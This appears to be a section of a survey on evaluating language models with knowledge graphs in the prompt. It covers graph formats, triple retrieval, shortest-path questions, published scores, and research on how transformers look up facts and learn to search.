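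In *A Systematic Exploration of Knowledge Graph Alignment with Large Language Models*, Tian, Xing and colleagues compared 13 formats on 15 models, from one with 125 million parameters up to GPT-4o. Plain lists of triples performed best on average. Sentences did worse because the model that wrote them often left out information or made it up. Specialised languages for describing graphs, which look like computer code, did badly with small models but about as well as triples with ChatGPT and GPT-4o.

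Tian and colleagues tried 14 ways of separating the parts of a triple, and the best averaged 10.7 points more than the worst. They also report that choosing the best preparation of the graph raised four models' scores by an average of 7.3 points. That figure matches the average gap between each model's ordinary result and the best of nine alternatives, all measured on the same test questions. The best of nine results is usually partly due to luck, so the gain would probably be smaller on new questions. When Tian and colleagues combined the best format, order and separators for ChatGPT, its score fell slightly, from 76.1 to 75.1.

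One of the nine alternatives added a reverse link for every triple, so each entity's incoming links also appeared as outgoing ones. This raised Llama 3 8B's score from 77.4 to 88.2 but lowered Llama 2 7B's from 72.3 to 68.2. The reverse links are harmless for questions that follow a chain to an answer, but they change the graph for counting questions because they double every entity's total degree.

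The grouping of links already mattered in early work on graphs without relation names. *Talk like a Graph* (Fatemi, Halcrow and Perozzi, 2023) tested Google's PaLM 62B on random graphs written in nine ways, including lists of number pairs, lists that grouped each entity's neighbours, and descriptions of friendships between named people. When asked to list an entity's neighbours, the model scored 53.8% with grouped neighbours, 19.8% with number pairs and 4.0% with friendships.

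The best format depended on the question here too. Using numbers as names helped when the answer was a number, while people's names sometimes helped with yes/no questions. PaLM 62B was so weak that its scores are now only of historical interest. It averaged 44.5% when asked whether two entities were linked, below the 54% it would have scored by always answering no. Listing each entity's neighbours together still helps, at least for small models. *Graph Property Inference in Small Language Models* (2026) reports lower error with this format than with a list of links, although the models estimated graph properties poorly in both.

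### Formats and newer models

A larger comparison, of 41 models released up to April 2025, found no format that suited all of them. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for RDF Knowledge Graph Related Tasks*, Meyer, Frey and colleagues (2025) ran 26 tasks, 20 times each on proprietary models and 50 times each on open ones. The tasks include finding the person with the most incoming links and the shortest connection between two entities. Across all tasks, eight models did significantly better with Turtle, eight did significantly better with JSON-LD, and 25 showed no significant difference. With one test per model at the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce about two significant differences.

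The reasoning models o1, o1-mini and DeepSeek-R1 showed no significant preference between JSON-LD and Turtle on any task. They may read both formats equally well, but o1 and o1-mini had only 20 runs per task, which makes a difference harder to detect. The smallest Qwen2 model also showed no preference, but that was because it did badly with both formats. When the results from all models were combined, JSON-LD worked better for finding the person with the most links, and Turtle worked better for looking up answers.

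Canedo's 2026 experiments use the most recent models in this group of studies, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Canedo wrote the same subgraphs in seven formats, among them sentences, a table, Turtle and JSON-LD. On one-hop questions, the best and worst formats scored 0.234 apart on a scale from 0 to 1. The difference matched whether the format spelled out the names of relations, which suggests that codes lowered scores more than brackets or length did. The spread between formats was 2.6 times as large for the three cheaper models as for the three stronger ones.

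On three-hop questions, the spread was only 0.036. Canedo concludes that format matters for reading single facts but not for reasoning with several. The spread could also be small because the three-hop questions came from the collection in which most subgraphs lacked the answer, and changing the format does not add missing facts.

Other recent work also finds that strong models depend less on the format. Herbst and colleagues compared small Qwen models, versions of them with extra training on graph tasks, and OpenAI's larger gpt-oss models. The gpt-oss models performed fairly consistently whether the same graph was written as a list of links or as lists of neighbours. The models with extra training were the most sensitive to format, because they had specialised in the one they trained on. *PetriBench* (2026) tests models on Petri nets, which are diagrams of processes in which markers move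 between places. Rewriting the nets in three formats shifted the scores slightly but almost never changed which levels were hardest. Format mattered much more when models had to find the fewest steps to a target, and formats with more explicit structure helped on that task.

Tian and colleagues found no order of triples that was best for every model. Canedo tried five orders, including a random one, and found differences of about 0.005 with both 50 and 200 triples. Canedo's questions ask for the end of a chain, and a model can find each link wherever it appears in the list. Questions that count links or look for the highest degree depend more on the order. Sorting by subject gives outgoing links an advantage and shuffling removes it, so a tester who reports scores on these questions should also report the order of the list.

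## Triple retrieval: finding one stated fact

The answer to a triple retrieval question about (Belmora, member of, Northern League) is yes, because the example graph contains that line. The answer for (Corlund, member of, Northern League) is no, even though Corlund, the relation and the league all appear in other lines.

### Making true and false triples

Markowitz and colleagues drew triples from the sampled graph for half of their questions, so the answer to these is yes. For the other half, where the answer is no, they replaced the subject, relation or object of a triple with another from the same graph and checked that the graph did not contain the result. Replacing Belmora with Corlund in the first triple above gives the second.

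Most random replacements are much easier to reject than that one. Eight other entities could replace the object of (Belmora, member of, Northern League), but only the Harbour Pact gives a plausible triple. The rest give triples such as (Belmora, member of, Tesh), in which a country belongs to a language, and a model can reject these without looking at the graph. Replacing the subject gives five false triples, of which only the ones about Corlund and Estoria are plausible.

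Random replacement also leaves some kinds of misreading undetected. A model that ignores relations and direction, and answers yes whenever the two names occur together in some triple, would get every true question right. It would also get nearly every false question made by replacing the subject or object right, since the new pair is seldom linked. It would fail only when the relation had been replaced. If the three kinds of replacement are equally common, that model scores about 0.83. A model that reads relations but ignores direction would score close to 1.

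Harder false triples close these gaps. The table shows some for the worked graph.

| How the false triple is made | Example | What the model has to read correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Random object | (Belmora, member of, Tesh) | nothing in the graph |
| Object of the same kind | (Belmora, member of, Harbour Pact) | which group Belmora belongs to |
| Same two entities, new relation | (Arvenia, diplomatic relation, Belmora) | which relation links them |
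| Same triple, reversed | (Dravia, diplomatic relation, Estoria) | which entity is the subject |

Diplomatic relations hold both ways, so a model may infer that the reversed triple is true and answer yes. The prompt should specify that only triples written in the graph count. A better choice is a relation that holds in only one direction between entities of the same kind, so that both orders read naturally but only one is right. The Countries graph has such a relation, "followed by", which links a historical country to its successor.

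When the graph uses real names, deleted triples also make hard questions. Cutting a neighbourhood down to 200 triples removes many true facts, and a question about one of them tests whether the model answers from the prompt or from what it learned in training.

The true and false halves should also mention the same entities equally often. Well-connected entities appear more often in true triples than in false ones made by random replacement. The Northern League is the object of 4 of the 12 triples in the worked graph, but would be drawn as a replacement object only about one time in nine. A model that answered yes whenever a hub appeared could therefore do slightly better than guessing. Testers can avoid this by pairing each true triple with a false version of it and asking about both on the same graph. *One Thousand and One Pairs* (2024), which tests whether models understand whole novels,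 uses such pairs, written by people who had read the books.

### Scores by model and format

Triple retrieval was the easiest of the five tasks in Markowitz and colleagues' experiments, with a mean score of 0.862. The table gives the scores with real names. Each score is the share of 100 questions answered correctly, so a gap of 0.02 is two questions.

| Model | Triple list | YAML | JSON | RDF Turtle | JSON-LD | Mean |
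|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Nova Pro | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Nova Lite | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.85 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.53 |

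Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest model, did about as well as guessing, which would score 0.50 on these questions. It pulls the mean down, since the other six models average 0.92. With a triple list, those six all scored between 0.97 and 1.00, so even in 2024 questions of this type were too easy to rank any but the weakest models.

Turtle and JSON-LD lowered the scores of the weaker models most. GPT-4o mini scored 0.31 lower with JSON-LD than with the triple list, Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.21 lower, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.02 lower. Because these formats use codes, a model has to translate both names and the relation before it can look for the line that joins them. The longer prompts may also account for part of the drop.

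### How a transformer finds a fact in its prompt

Each layer of a transformer runs several attention calculations in parallel, called heads, and each head learns its own rule for which earlier positions to weight most heavily. Some heads learn to match and copy. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes a pair of heads that continues a repeated sequence. If token B followed token A earlier in the text and A has just appeared again, the pair makes the model more likely to predict B next.

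The pair works in two steps:

1. A head in an early layer copies into each position some information about the token before it. The position holding B now also carries a trace of A.
2. A head in a later layer, the induction head, compares the current token with those traces. It gives most weight to the position whose preceding token matches, and raises the probability of the token found there.

Two layers are necessary because B and the second A initially share no information, as *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains. The first layer creates the link that the second layer uses.

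Suppose a prompt ends with "(Estoria, member of," and the model must complete it from the worked graph. Matching only the words "member of" would favour the Northern League, which follows them four times, over the Harbour Pact, which follows them once. The right answer requires matching "Estoria" as well. Olsson and colleagues' definition of an induction head allows for this, since the head may match several recent tokens. They also propose that large models contain looser versions that match similar tokens as well as identical ones. Their evidence that these heads help models use earlier text is strongest for small attention-only networks, where removing the heads greatly reduced that ability. For large models, the evidence is mostly correlational.

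*Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) reports later experiments that intervened directly on larger models. In Llama 3 8B, blocking only the match-and-copy pattern in 1% of the induction heads hurt performance about as much as removing those heads entirely. The tasks used the same mechanism to pick up a pattern from examples in the prompt, rather than to find a stated fact.

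Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, studied the lookup of a single fact with the needle-in-a-haystack test, which hides one sentence (the needle) in a long unrelated text (the haystack) and asks about it. As the model wrote its answer, they recorded how often each attention head put its greatest weight on the needle token the model was writing. Only 3% to 6% of heads did so for at least a tenth of the needle's tokens. Wu and colleagues call these retrieval heads and found them in every model they examined, across four model families.

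Switching off the top 50 retrieval heads, about 5% of all heads, lowered every model's score on the needle test to below 50, while switching off 50 random heads lowered scores far less. The models still wrote fluently. Asked for the best thing to do in San Francisco, one recommended going to the beach, when the correct answer was to eat a sandwich in Dolores Park. With only some of the retrieval heads off, models retrieved only part of the sentence.

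These experiments bear only indirectly on yes/no questions about a triple, because answering them does not require copying. The same mechanism could still answer them. As the model processes the triple in the question, the matching heads would retrieve the objects that followed the same subject and relation in the graph, and later layers could check whether any of them matches the object in the question. If none did, the model would judge the triple false.

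A model may have more than one way to find the right entity. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) distinguishes three for text that lists entities in groups, as a triple list does. The model can retrieve whatever is at the group's position, find the group by the name it contains, or follow a pointer directly to the answer entity. Earlier research favoured the positional explanation. A model that relied on position alone would have difficulty with a long list of similar lines, because it would have to tell the 140th group from the 141st.

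### When lookup fails

With only 200 triples in the prompt, the fact is never far from the question, and the question repeats the fact's exact words. Lookup becomes less reliable when the prompt is longer, when other facts resemble the right one, or when the question uses different words from the fact.

The effect of length is hard to measure with most graph questions, because a larger graph also makes the problem harder. Triple retrieval largely avoids this, since the answer depends on one line however many others surround it. Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) applies the same principle to ordinary text. Chroma makes retrieval software, so it has a commercial interest in the limits of long prompts. It gave 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the same question and the same "needle" (the text containing the answer), and varied only the amount of surrounding text. All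 the models became less accurate as the text grew. The needle's position, tested at 11 places in the text, made no notable difference.

In a second experiment, Chroma asked models 306 questions about a long chat history, once with the whole history in the prompt (about 113,000 tokens) and once with only the relevant parts (about 300 tokens). Every model did markedly better with the short prompt. Letting models reason at length raised both scores, but a gap remained. At 13 tokens per triple, 113,000 tokens would hold about 8,700 triples, over forty times as many as Markowitz and colleagues used.

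Chroma also separates irrelevant text from distractors, which are on the same topic as the needle but do not answer the question. For a needle about the best writing tip from a college classmate, one distractor gave the best tip from a college professor. Adding a single distractor lowered accuracy and adding four lowered it further, especially in longer prompts. When they failed, Claude models tended to say that they could not find an answer, while GPT models more often gave a confident wrong one.

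A knowledge graph is full of distractors by this definition. For the question about Corlund and the Northern League, the other four "member of" triples that end in the league are each one word away from a match. The needle test is also easier because the target sentence stands out and the background is on another subject, and neither is true of a triple list. So a model's needle score probably overstates how well it will look up triples in a graph of the same length.

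Shared wording between the question and the needle is the third aid. *NoLiMa* (2025) is a needle test whose questions have almost no words in common with the needle. In one example, the needle is that Yuki lives next to the Kiasma museum, and the question is which character has been to Helsinki. The model needs the outside fact that the museum is in Helsinki to connect the two. Chroma points out that 72.4% of NoLiMa's question-needle pairs require such outside knowledge, so a low score can reflect missing knowledge as well as failed retrieval.

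Missing knowledge cannot explain a score that falls as the prompt grows, since the required knowledge stays the same. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) gives scores for two small models on NoLiMa and on a question-answering task with more conventional wording:

| Model and task | 4,000 tokens | 8,000 | 16,000 | 32,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
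| Qwen2.5 7B, NoLiMa | 36.7% | 32.9% | 27.2% | 17.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, question answering | 86.4% | 82.4% | 80.8% | 77.0% |
| Qwen3 4B, NoLiMa | 30.6% | 19.4% | 10.3% | 4.0% |
| Qwen3 4B, question answering | 85.2% | 80.0% | 77.0% | 75.4% |

Between the shortest and longest prompts, the models lost about a tenth of their question-answering score but more than half of their NoLiMa score. The paper's method, which adjusts, based on the question, how the model encodes positions in the text, raised Qwen2.5 7B's average on NoLiMa from 28.5% to 46.1%. This suggests the model often had the knowledge it needed but failed to find the sentence.

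The retrieval heads help explain the pattern. *HeadMem* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) identifies the 16 of 1,024 heads in Llama 3.1 8B that best find the answer to a question, and describes them as token-matching heads. In texts of 128,000 tokens, these heads alone picked out 2,048 tokens that included the answer for 80.9% of questions, against 69.3% for BM25, a standard keyword search. They also beat BM25 by 24 points on NoLiMa at 8,000 tokens, where keyword matching doesn't help. So they must also match related meanings, as Olsson and colleagues proposed, though the falling scores above indicate that such matches are easier to miss in a long text.

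These newest measurements come from small models, and the models that Chroma tested date from mid-2025 or earlier. The leading models of late 2026 probably handle longer prompts, but a tester can check the same three factors on any model. The tester can enlarge the graph from 200 triples to 2,000 while keeping the question the same, take the false triples from the harder rows of the table above, and word the question differently from the graph, asking "Do people in Dravia use Tesh for government business?" where the graph has "official language". The tester can also reverse the lookup, as in OpenAI's GraphWalks test, which includes questions about which entities link to a given one.

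### Recalling a triple without the graph

A model may also know a triple from training, which a yes/no question with no graph in the prompt can test. Sahu, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *A Graph Perspective to Probe Structural Patterns of Knowledge*, turned triples from five knowledge graphs into sentences and asked five models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, to judge each one true or false from memory. The models recognised most facts about entities in graphs drawn from Wikipedia but far fewer about drugs or politics. They also did better on entities with many links, probably because these appear more often in training text.

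Recall varies with the subject in a way that lookup in the prompt should not. The group's follow-up, *Knowledge Homophily in Large Language Models* (2025), found that Llama 3 8B accepted 63.3% of the triples from a Wikipedia-based graph and 17.8% of those from a pharmaceutical one. If the pharmaceutical triples were in the prompt, the model would only have to match names. Wu and colleagues found a similar separation between recall and lookup inside a model. When they switched off the retrieval heads of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, its scores on three standard tests barely changed if it answered at once, apparently from memory, but fell if it wrote out its reasoning first and so had to refer back to the question.

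Sahu and colleagues asked only about true triples, so a model that always answered "true" would score 100%. This makes one of their later results hard to interpret. They trained two models further on 4,000 triples from each graph, then asked about triples they had held back. Even when they chose the training triples at random, the share of held-back triples that the models accepted as true rose in nine of ten cases, in one from 63.3% to 86.4%. The models may have generalised from related facts, or the training may only have made them more likely to answer "true". Asking about false triples as well, as Markowitz and colleagues did, would distinguish these explanations.

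### Using the score

A model that scores near 1 on random swaps can read the format well enough to match names and, for the most part, relations. Reversed triples are needed to test whether it also tracks direction, which matters when a question distinguishes incoming from outgoing links. Neither test shows whether the model can combine facts. Even if it got each lookup right 98% of the time, with independent errors, it would get all ten lookups in a ten-link count right only about 82% of the time.

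A low score on triple retrieval is more informative than a high one. GPT-4o mini scored 0.67 with JSON-LD, so it misread a large share of single facts, and a wrong path or count from the same prompts is weak evidence about its ability to search or count. Testers should run triple retrieval first, in the format and at the graph size they plan to use, and change the format if a capable model scores well below 1.

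## Shortest path: linking two entities

No triple in the worked graph mentions both Arvenia and Estoria, so finding how they connect takes a search. The standard method, breadth-first search, visits every entity one link from the start, then every entity two links away, and so on until it reaches the target. If steps may go in either direction, it proceeds like this:

| Links from Arvenia | New entities | Reached from |
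|---|---|---|
| 1 | Belmora, Corlund, Northern League | Arvenia |
| 2 | Tesh | Corlund |
| 2 | Dravia, Fenwick | Northern League |
| 3 | Estoria | Dravia, Fenwick |

Following the last column back from Estoria gives the path. Estoria has two possible predecessors, so two paths of three links tie:

- Arvenia, Northern League, Dravia, Estoria
- Arvenia, Northern League, Fenwick, Estoria

If steps may only go from subject to object, the search reaches Belmora, Corlund, the Northern League and Tesh, and then stops. The only link into Estoria comes from Fenwick, and no triple has Fenwick as its object, so there is no path.

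### Ties, direction and missing paths

A tester can deal with ties by accepting every shortest path, or by asking only about pairs that have just one, such as Corlund and Estoria, whose only three-link path goes through Tesh and Dravia. Shirai and colleagues instead accept only the path that breadth-first search finds when it visits entities in order of ID number. If the order were alphabetical, this rule would accept the path through Dravia and reject the equally short one through Fenwick. A model that doesn't know the rule can lose points on such ties even when it finds a shortest path. Asking only for the entities on the path, not the relations, avoids another kind of tie, where two relations link the same pair.

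Ignoring direction suits knowledge graphs because the choice of subject in a triple is often arbitrary, as it is for a shared border. It also makes the question harder, as Markowitz and colleagues point out, because the model has to read some triples in reverse. For instance, the step from the Northern League to Dravia uses a triple that begins with Dravia. The prompt should state whether links can be followed in both directions. Otherwise, a model that assumes one-way links would correctly conclude that Arvenia and Estoria are unconnected, but a tester who allows both directions would mark it wrong.

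The tester also has to decide whether to include pairs with no path. Including them tests whether a model can establish that a path is missing, which requires searching everything reachable from the starting entity. However, a model that always answers "no path" will get all of these pairs right. Shirai and colleagues include such pairs, for which the correct answer is an empty list. Reporting scores separately for pairs with and without a path helps identify models that always answer "no path" or always assume a path exists.

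A model can also guess that a hub links the two entities. The worked graph has fifteen pairs of countries, and a model that always put the Northern League between the two would be right on five of them without searching. The number of possible chains therefore overstates how hard a path is to guess in a graph with hubs. A tester can measure the score from this kind of guessing by trying the same guess on every question, and can lower it by leaving out pairs that share a hub.

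### The scores and errors of seven models

Markowitz and colleagues keep one shortest path intact in each sampled graph, but they accept any shortest path between the two entities in the full Countries graph, including paths broken by the random deletion of triples. For example, if the worked graph were the full graph and the sample had lost the triple (Fenwick, diplomatic relation, Estoria), an answer that went through Fenwick would still score 1, although the model is told to use only the facts in the prompt.

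This rule never rejects a correct answer, but with real names it can reward answers from memory. Recomputing the shortest paths on each finished sample removes the problem.

Shortest path was the hardest of the five tasks, with a mean score of 0.075 for real names and 0.055 for invented ones. The table gives the scores for real names.

| Model | Triple list | YAML | JSON | RDF Turtle | JSON-LD | Mean |
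|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nova Pro | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.27 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.23 | 0.10 |
| Nova Lite | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

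Nova Pro accounts for half of the average. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was by far the best of the seven models at naming the highest-degree node, but it got none of its 1,000 path prompts right. This was partly because it often wrote out its working, and exact-match scoring counts only the bare path as correct.

Nova Pro found the most paths in Turtle and JSON-LD, even though it read single facts least accurately in those formats. When Markowitz and colleagues marked the answers less strictly, Llama 3.3 70B also did very well with both formats. The researchers suspect that something about these formats suits path questions but do not identify it.

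Accuracy fell as the correct path grew longer, and only one question had a path of length 5, so the scores mostly reflect short searches. Most of the paths the models gave were shorter than the correct one. The sample contains no shorter path, so these answers must include an invented link or fail to join the two entities. A common mistake was to link the two entities directly when they only shared a property. A model that answered "Arvenia, Fenwick" because both belong to the Northern League would have found the right connection but left out the League.

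Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered a large share of the questions by saying that no path existed. A model that follows links only from subject to object would often reach that conclusion. A tester can check whether this is the cause by comparing each "no path" answer with the result of a search that follows links only in that direction.

### Search in an early benchmark

The models had more trouble choosing which links to look up and keeping track of where each one led than reading single facts. Six of the seven models averaged 0.92 on triple retrieval. At that rate, three lookups in a row would all succeed about 78% of the time, so misreading single facts cannot explain scores this low.

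Wang, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Can Language Models Solve Graph Problems in Natural Language?*, found signs of this in older models. Their benchmark, NLGraph, contains 29,370 graph problems in ordinary language. In its shortest-path questions, the links have weights but no direction or relation name, and the shortest path is the one with the smallest total weight. They mainly tested text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model of the GPT-3 family, and also calculated the expected score for choosing at random among the valid paths.

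| Prompt | 5–10 entities | 11–20 entities |
|---|---|---|
| Random valid path | 6.1% | 6.7% |
| Question only | 29.4% | 21.0% |
| With five solved examples | 31.1% | 26.0% |
| With five examples that include the working | 63.9% | 29.5% |

Worked examples doubled the score on the small graphs but barely changed it on the larger ones. The model could imitate a short search but could not extend it to more steps.

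NLGraph also gives partial credit for a path that is valid but too long. The credit is 1 divided by the path's rank, which is the number of shorter paths plus one. In the worked graph, the four-link path from Arvenia to Estoria through Corlund, Tesh and Dravia is longer than two other paths, so it would earn a third of a point. Partial credit distinguishes a model that finds a longer valid path from one that makes up links.

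One pair of results doesn't fit the definition. When Wang and colleagues told the model to think step by step but gave it no examples, it scored 8.9% on exact match and 62.4% on partial credit on the small graphs. If exact match had accepted every shortest path, the partial-credit score could not have exceeded about 54%, because any other path earns at most half a point. Exact match must therefore have rejected some shortest paths, perhaps because the questions also asked for the total weight.

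Wang and colleagues suspected that the model judged whether two entities were connected by how often the text mentioned them. Entities with more links are mentioned more often and are more likely to be connected, so this shortcut works on random graphs. They built two sets of questions on which it gives the wrong answer. In one, the two entities are the ends of a long chain, so they are connected but each appears only once. In the other, they lie in separate dense clusters, so they appear often but are not connected. With worked examples in the prompt, the model's accuracy was 85.3% on ordinary questions, 40.8% on the chains and 85.0% on the clusters.

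A model that only counted mentions would have failed on both sets. The ends of a chain are also much further apart than two random entities in a dense graph, so the drop may only reflect a longer search. A tester who wants to detect mention counting should compare pairs of entities that are the same distance apart but differ in how often the text mentions them.

### Training a network to search

Researchers then trained small transformers from scratch so they could control what the networks had seen. In *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024), Bachmann and Nagarajan used star-shaped graphs, in which several arms of equal length spread from a centre. The network has to write the path from the centre to the end of a given arm. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) describes a simple solution, tracing the arm back from its end and reversing the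 result. Networks trained in the usual way, to predict each next token, still failed to learn the task.

The usual way of training makes the search hard to learn, because the network is always given the correct path so far. Each entity on an arm leads to only one other, so only the first step requires a search and every later step is a simple lookup. The network can therefore get most steps right without learning to search. The failure also depends on the type of network. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) reports that a transformer that reads the whole text at once, instead of from left to right, learned the task consistently.

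Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, showed how much the results depend on the training examples. Their graphs have one-way links and no loops, and the network names only the next entity on a path to the target. They measure difficulty by lookahead, the number of steps the network must search before the right choice is clear. If the path to the target has five links and the only other branch ends after two, the lookahead is two, because the network can rule out the wrong branch after two steps.

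In ordinary random graphs the lookahead is nearly always one or two. A network trained on such graphs did badly on deeper searches, even at depths it had occasionally seen. Another network, trained on examples in which every lookahead up to 20 was equally common, was almost perfect on graphs of up to 41 entities. A third, trained only on lookaheads up to 12, handled lookaheads of 13 and 14 but nothing longer. Test questions that use pairs drawn at random from a dense graph will also mostly have short paths, so a tester should choose the path lengths deliberately.

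Saparov and colleagues altered the successful network's attention weights one at a time and recorded which changes affected the answer, to work out how it searched. The results fit a method they call path merging. In this method, each entity's position holds the set of entities reachable from it in a few steps. At each layer, attention adds the set held by an entity at the edge of the current set. In the worked graph, Fenwick's set would begin with Estoria and the Northern League, and merging in Estoria's set would add Dravia and the Harbour Pact. Each merge can double the distance covered, so three merges can cover eight steps.

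With the network fixed at eight layers, the share of training runs that succeeded fell towards zero as the graphs grew. On graphs of 31 entities, bigger networks were no more reliable than small ones. Saparov and colleagues also had networks write out the search step by step, using depth-first search, which follows one branch to its end before backing up to try another. Networks with three layers could learn this, but learning again became harder as the graphs grew, and a bigger network didn't help. The researchers concluded that standard training would not give future transformers a robust ability to search.

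Ma and Sojoudi (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, prove that two layers can carry out a complete depth-first search with a width roughly proportional to the number of entities, so network size is not the obstacle to writing out a search. On a dense graph, a single layer would need a size that grows with the square of the number of entities. More layers let the network check further ahead before each written step, up to five links with five layers and 33 with eight.

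Ma and Sojoudi also prove that training can find the two-layer method, though they set the first layer by hand and chose the training examples to suit the proof. In their experiment, the trained network learned to choose valid steps on unseen random graphs of 16 entities. This is compatible with the failures Saparov and colleagues observed, since the networks in the Saparov study had to learn every layer.

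Depth-first search finds a path, but not necessarily the shortest one. Starting from Arvenia and taking neighbours in alphabetical order, it goes through Belmora, Corlund, Tesh and Dravia before it reaches Estoria, which takes five links instead of three. Ma and Sojoudi note that checking ahead does not fix this, because their network only checks whether a neighbour can reach the target within the limit. Belmora, Corlund and the Northern League all pass the check at Arvenia when the limit is five links, and the network takes the first. A model that can find paths may therefore still fail a shortest-path test, which is a reason to count valid but longer paths separately from invented ones.

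### Searching in one go and searching in writing

Large models have the same difficulty if they must answer without writing out their reasoning. Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026), in *The Depth Ceiling*, again used star graphs and asked only for the first step from the centre, so that models couldn't answer by simple lookup. They trained each network on arms of a single length, which prevented it from learning short searches first. A small network trained from scratch could search three steps. GPT-4o and Qwen3 32B reached five after further training, and GPT-5.4 reached seven with examples in the prompt and its hidden reasoning switched off. A model counts as reaching a depth if it beat random guessing there for at least one number of arms, so reliable searches are shorter.

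The number of steps mattered more than the number of entities. GPT-4o did no better than guessing on a graph of 13 entities with two six-step arms, but it handled larger graphs with shorter arms. Models trained on five-step arms could search up to eight steps, although none could learn six-step arms when trained on them from the start. Xu and colleagues conclude that discovering the method is harder than carrying it out. They explain the success of Saparov's group, whose training mixed short searches with long ones, the same way.

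The mistakes on longer arms resemble those that Markowitz and colleagues saw. Of Qwen2.5 7B's wrong answers, 95% lay on the correct arm, so the model had traced the arm back from the target but stopped before reaching the centre. A model that did the same on a knowledge graph would write too short a path, with an invented link at the start.

Writing the steps out removed the limit. After 20 rounds of training on written backtracking, models solved arms of twenty steps, the longest that Xu and colleagues tried. These results look much better than those for written search in Saparov's experiments, but a star is easier to search. Each entity on an arm has only one predecessor, so the model never has to choose between branches when tracing back. In an ordinary graph, it has to try several branches and keep track of the entities it has visited.

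*Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?* (2026) tested four models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-Chat, on finding the shortest path through mazes, where the corridors are the links. The mazes were written as lists of neighbours or drawn as grids. Without an instruction to reason, most models failed. The most common mistake was to head straight for the exit through the walls, which is equivalent to inventing a link in a knowledge graph. All the models improved greatly when told to reason step by step about the maze.

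Reasoning models write out their working without being told. In experiments by Schnabel and colleagues, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash were already very accurate at deciding whether a path exists. Newer tests, such as *GraphNIAH* (2026) and OpenAI's GraphWalks, use much longer prompts for questions about reachable entities. For a graph of 200 triples, whether the model may write out its working probably affects the score more than any other setting, so a tester should always report it.

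### What training on graph tasks transfers

Shirai and colleagues tested whether a model that learns some graph tasks gets better at others. They trained Phi-4-mini, a Microsoft model with about 4 billion parameters, on 3,000 examples each of counting entities, finding an entity's degree, breadth-first search and depth-first search. The examples showed the working, and the two search tasks asked only whether one entity could reach another. The model then answered over 98% of the search questions correctly. It did just as well on graphs of 140 to 160 entities, though its training graphs had at most 100.

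Without further training, it scored only 0.192 on shortest path, below the original model's 0.288 with three examples in the prompt. Thirty examples of shortest-path questions raised its score to 0.720, while the original model reached only 0.544 after the same thirty. So the earlier training helped, but the model still had to learn how to turn a search into an answer. A yes/no search can stop as soon as it finds the target, but a path question also requires following the steps back. The thirty examples may also have taught the answer layout and the rule for breaking ties, so part of the rise may not reflect better search.

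How far this carries over to other questions depends on whether they can be answered by checking if one node is reachable from another. The logic puzzles in PrOntoQA can, because each answer depends on whether a chain of rules leads from one statement to another. When Shirai and colleagues rewrote the puzzles as graphs in the layout used in training, accuracy rose from 0.470 to 0.998.

On 475 yes/no questions about Wikidata, with the relevant facts in the prompt as ordinary triples, the trained model scored 0.625 and the original 0.707. The training graphs had no relation names, and many of the questions involve comparing numbers or checking two facts at once. After thirty examples of such questions, written in a layout closer to the training graphs, the trained model scored 0.747 and the original 0.703. Training on plain graphs is therefore a weak substitute for training on knowledge graphs.

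### Shortcuts and the meaning of a short path

Markowitz and colleagues justify the task by suggesting that the shortest path between two entities is likely to represent their strongest association. They give the example of "my brother's employer", which is a more direct and informative link than "my mother's sister's nephew's employer". *Ground-Truth Subgraphs* can be used to check this idea because each of its questions comes with the triples used in the correct reasoning.

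One question in *Ground-Truth Subgraphs for Better Training and Evaluation of Knowledge Graph Augmented LLMs* asks for the canonisation status of Gregory the Illuminator's grandchild. The reasoning takes three links, from Gregory to his child St. Vrtanes I, from Vrtanes to his child St. Husik I, and from Husik to "saint". But Gregory is also a saint, so the shortest path from him to "saint" is a single link, which reaches the right answer without passing through the grandchild.

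Some shortcuts are harmless. Another question asks which country contains the administrative region that includes Nieuw-Weerdinge. The full reasoning goes through Emmen to the Netherlands, but Wikidata also links Nieuw-Weerdinge directly to the Netherlands, and that link supports the answer equally well.

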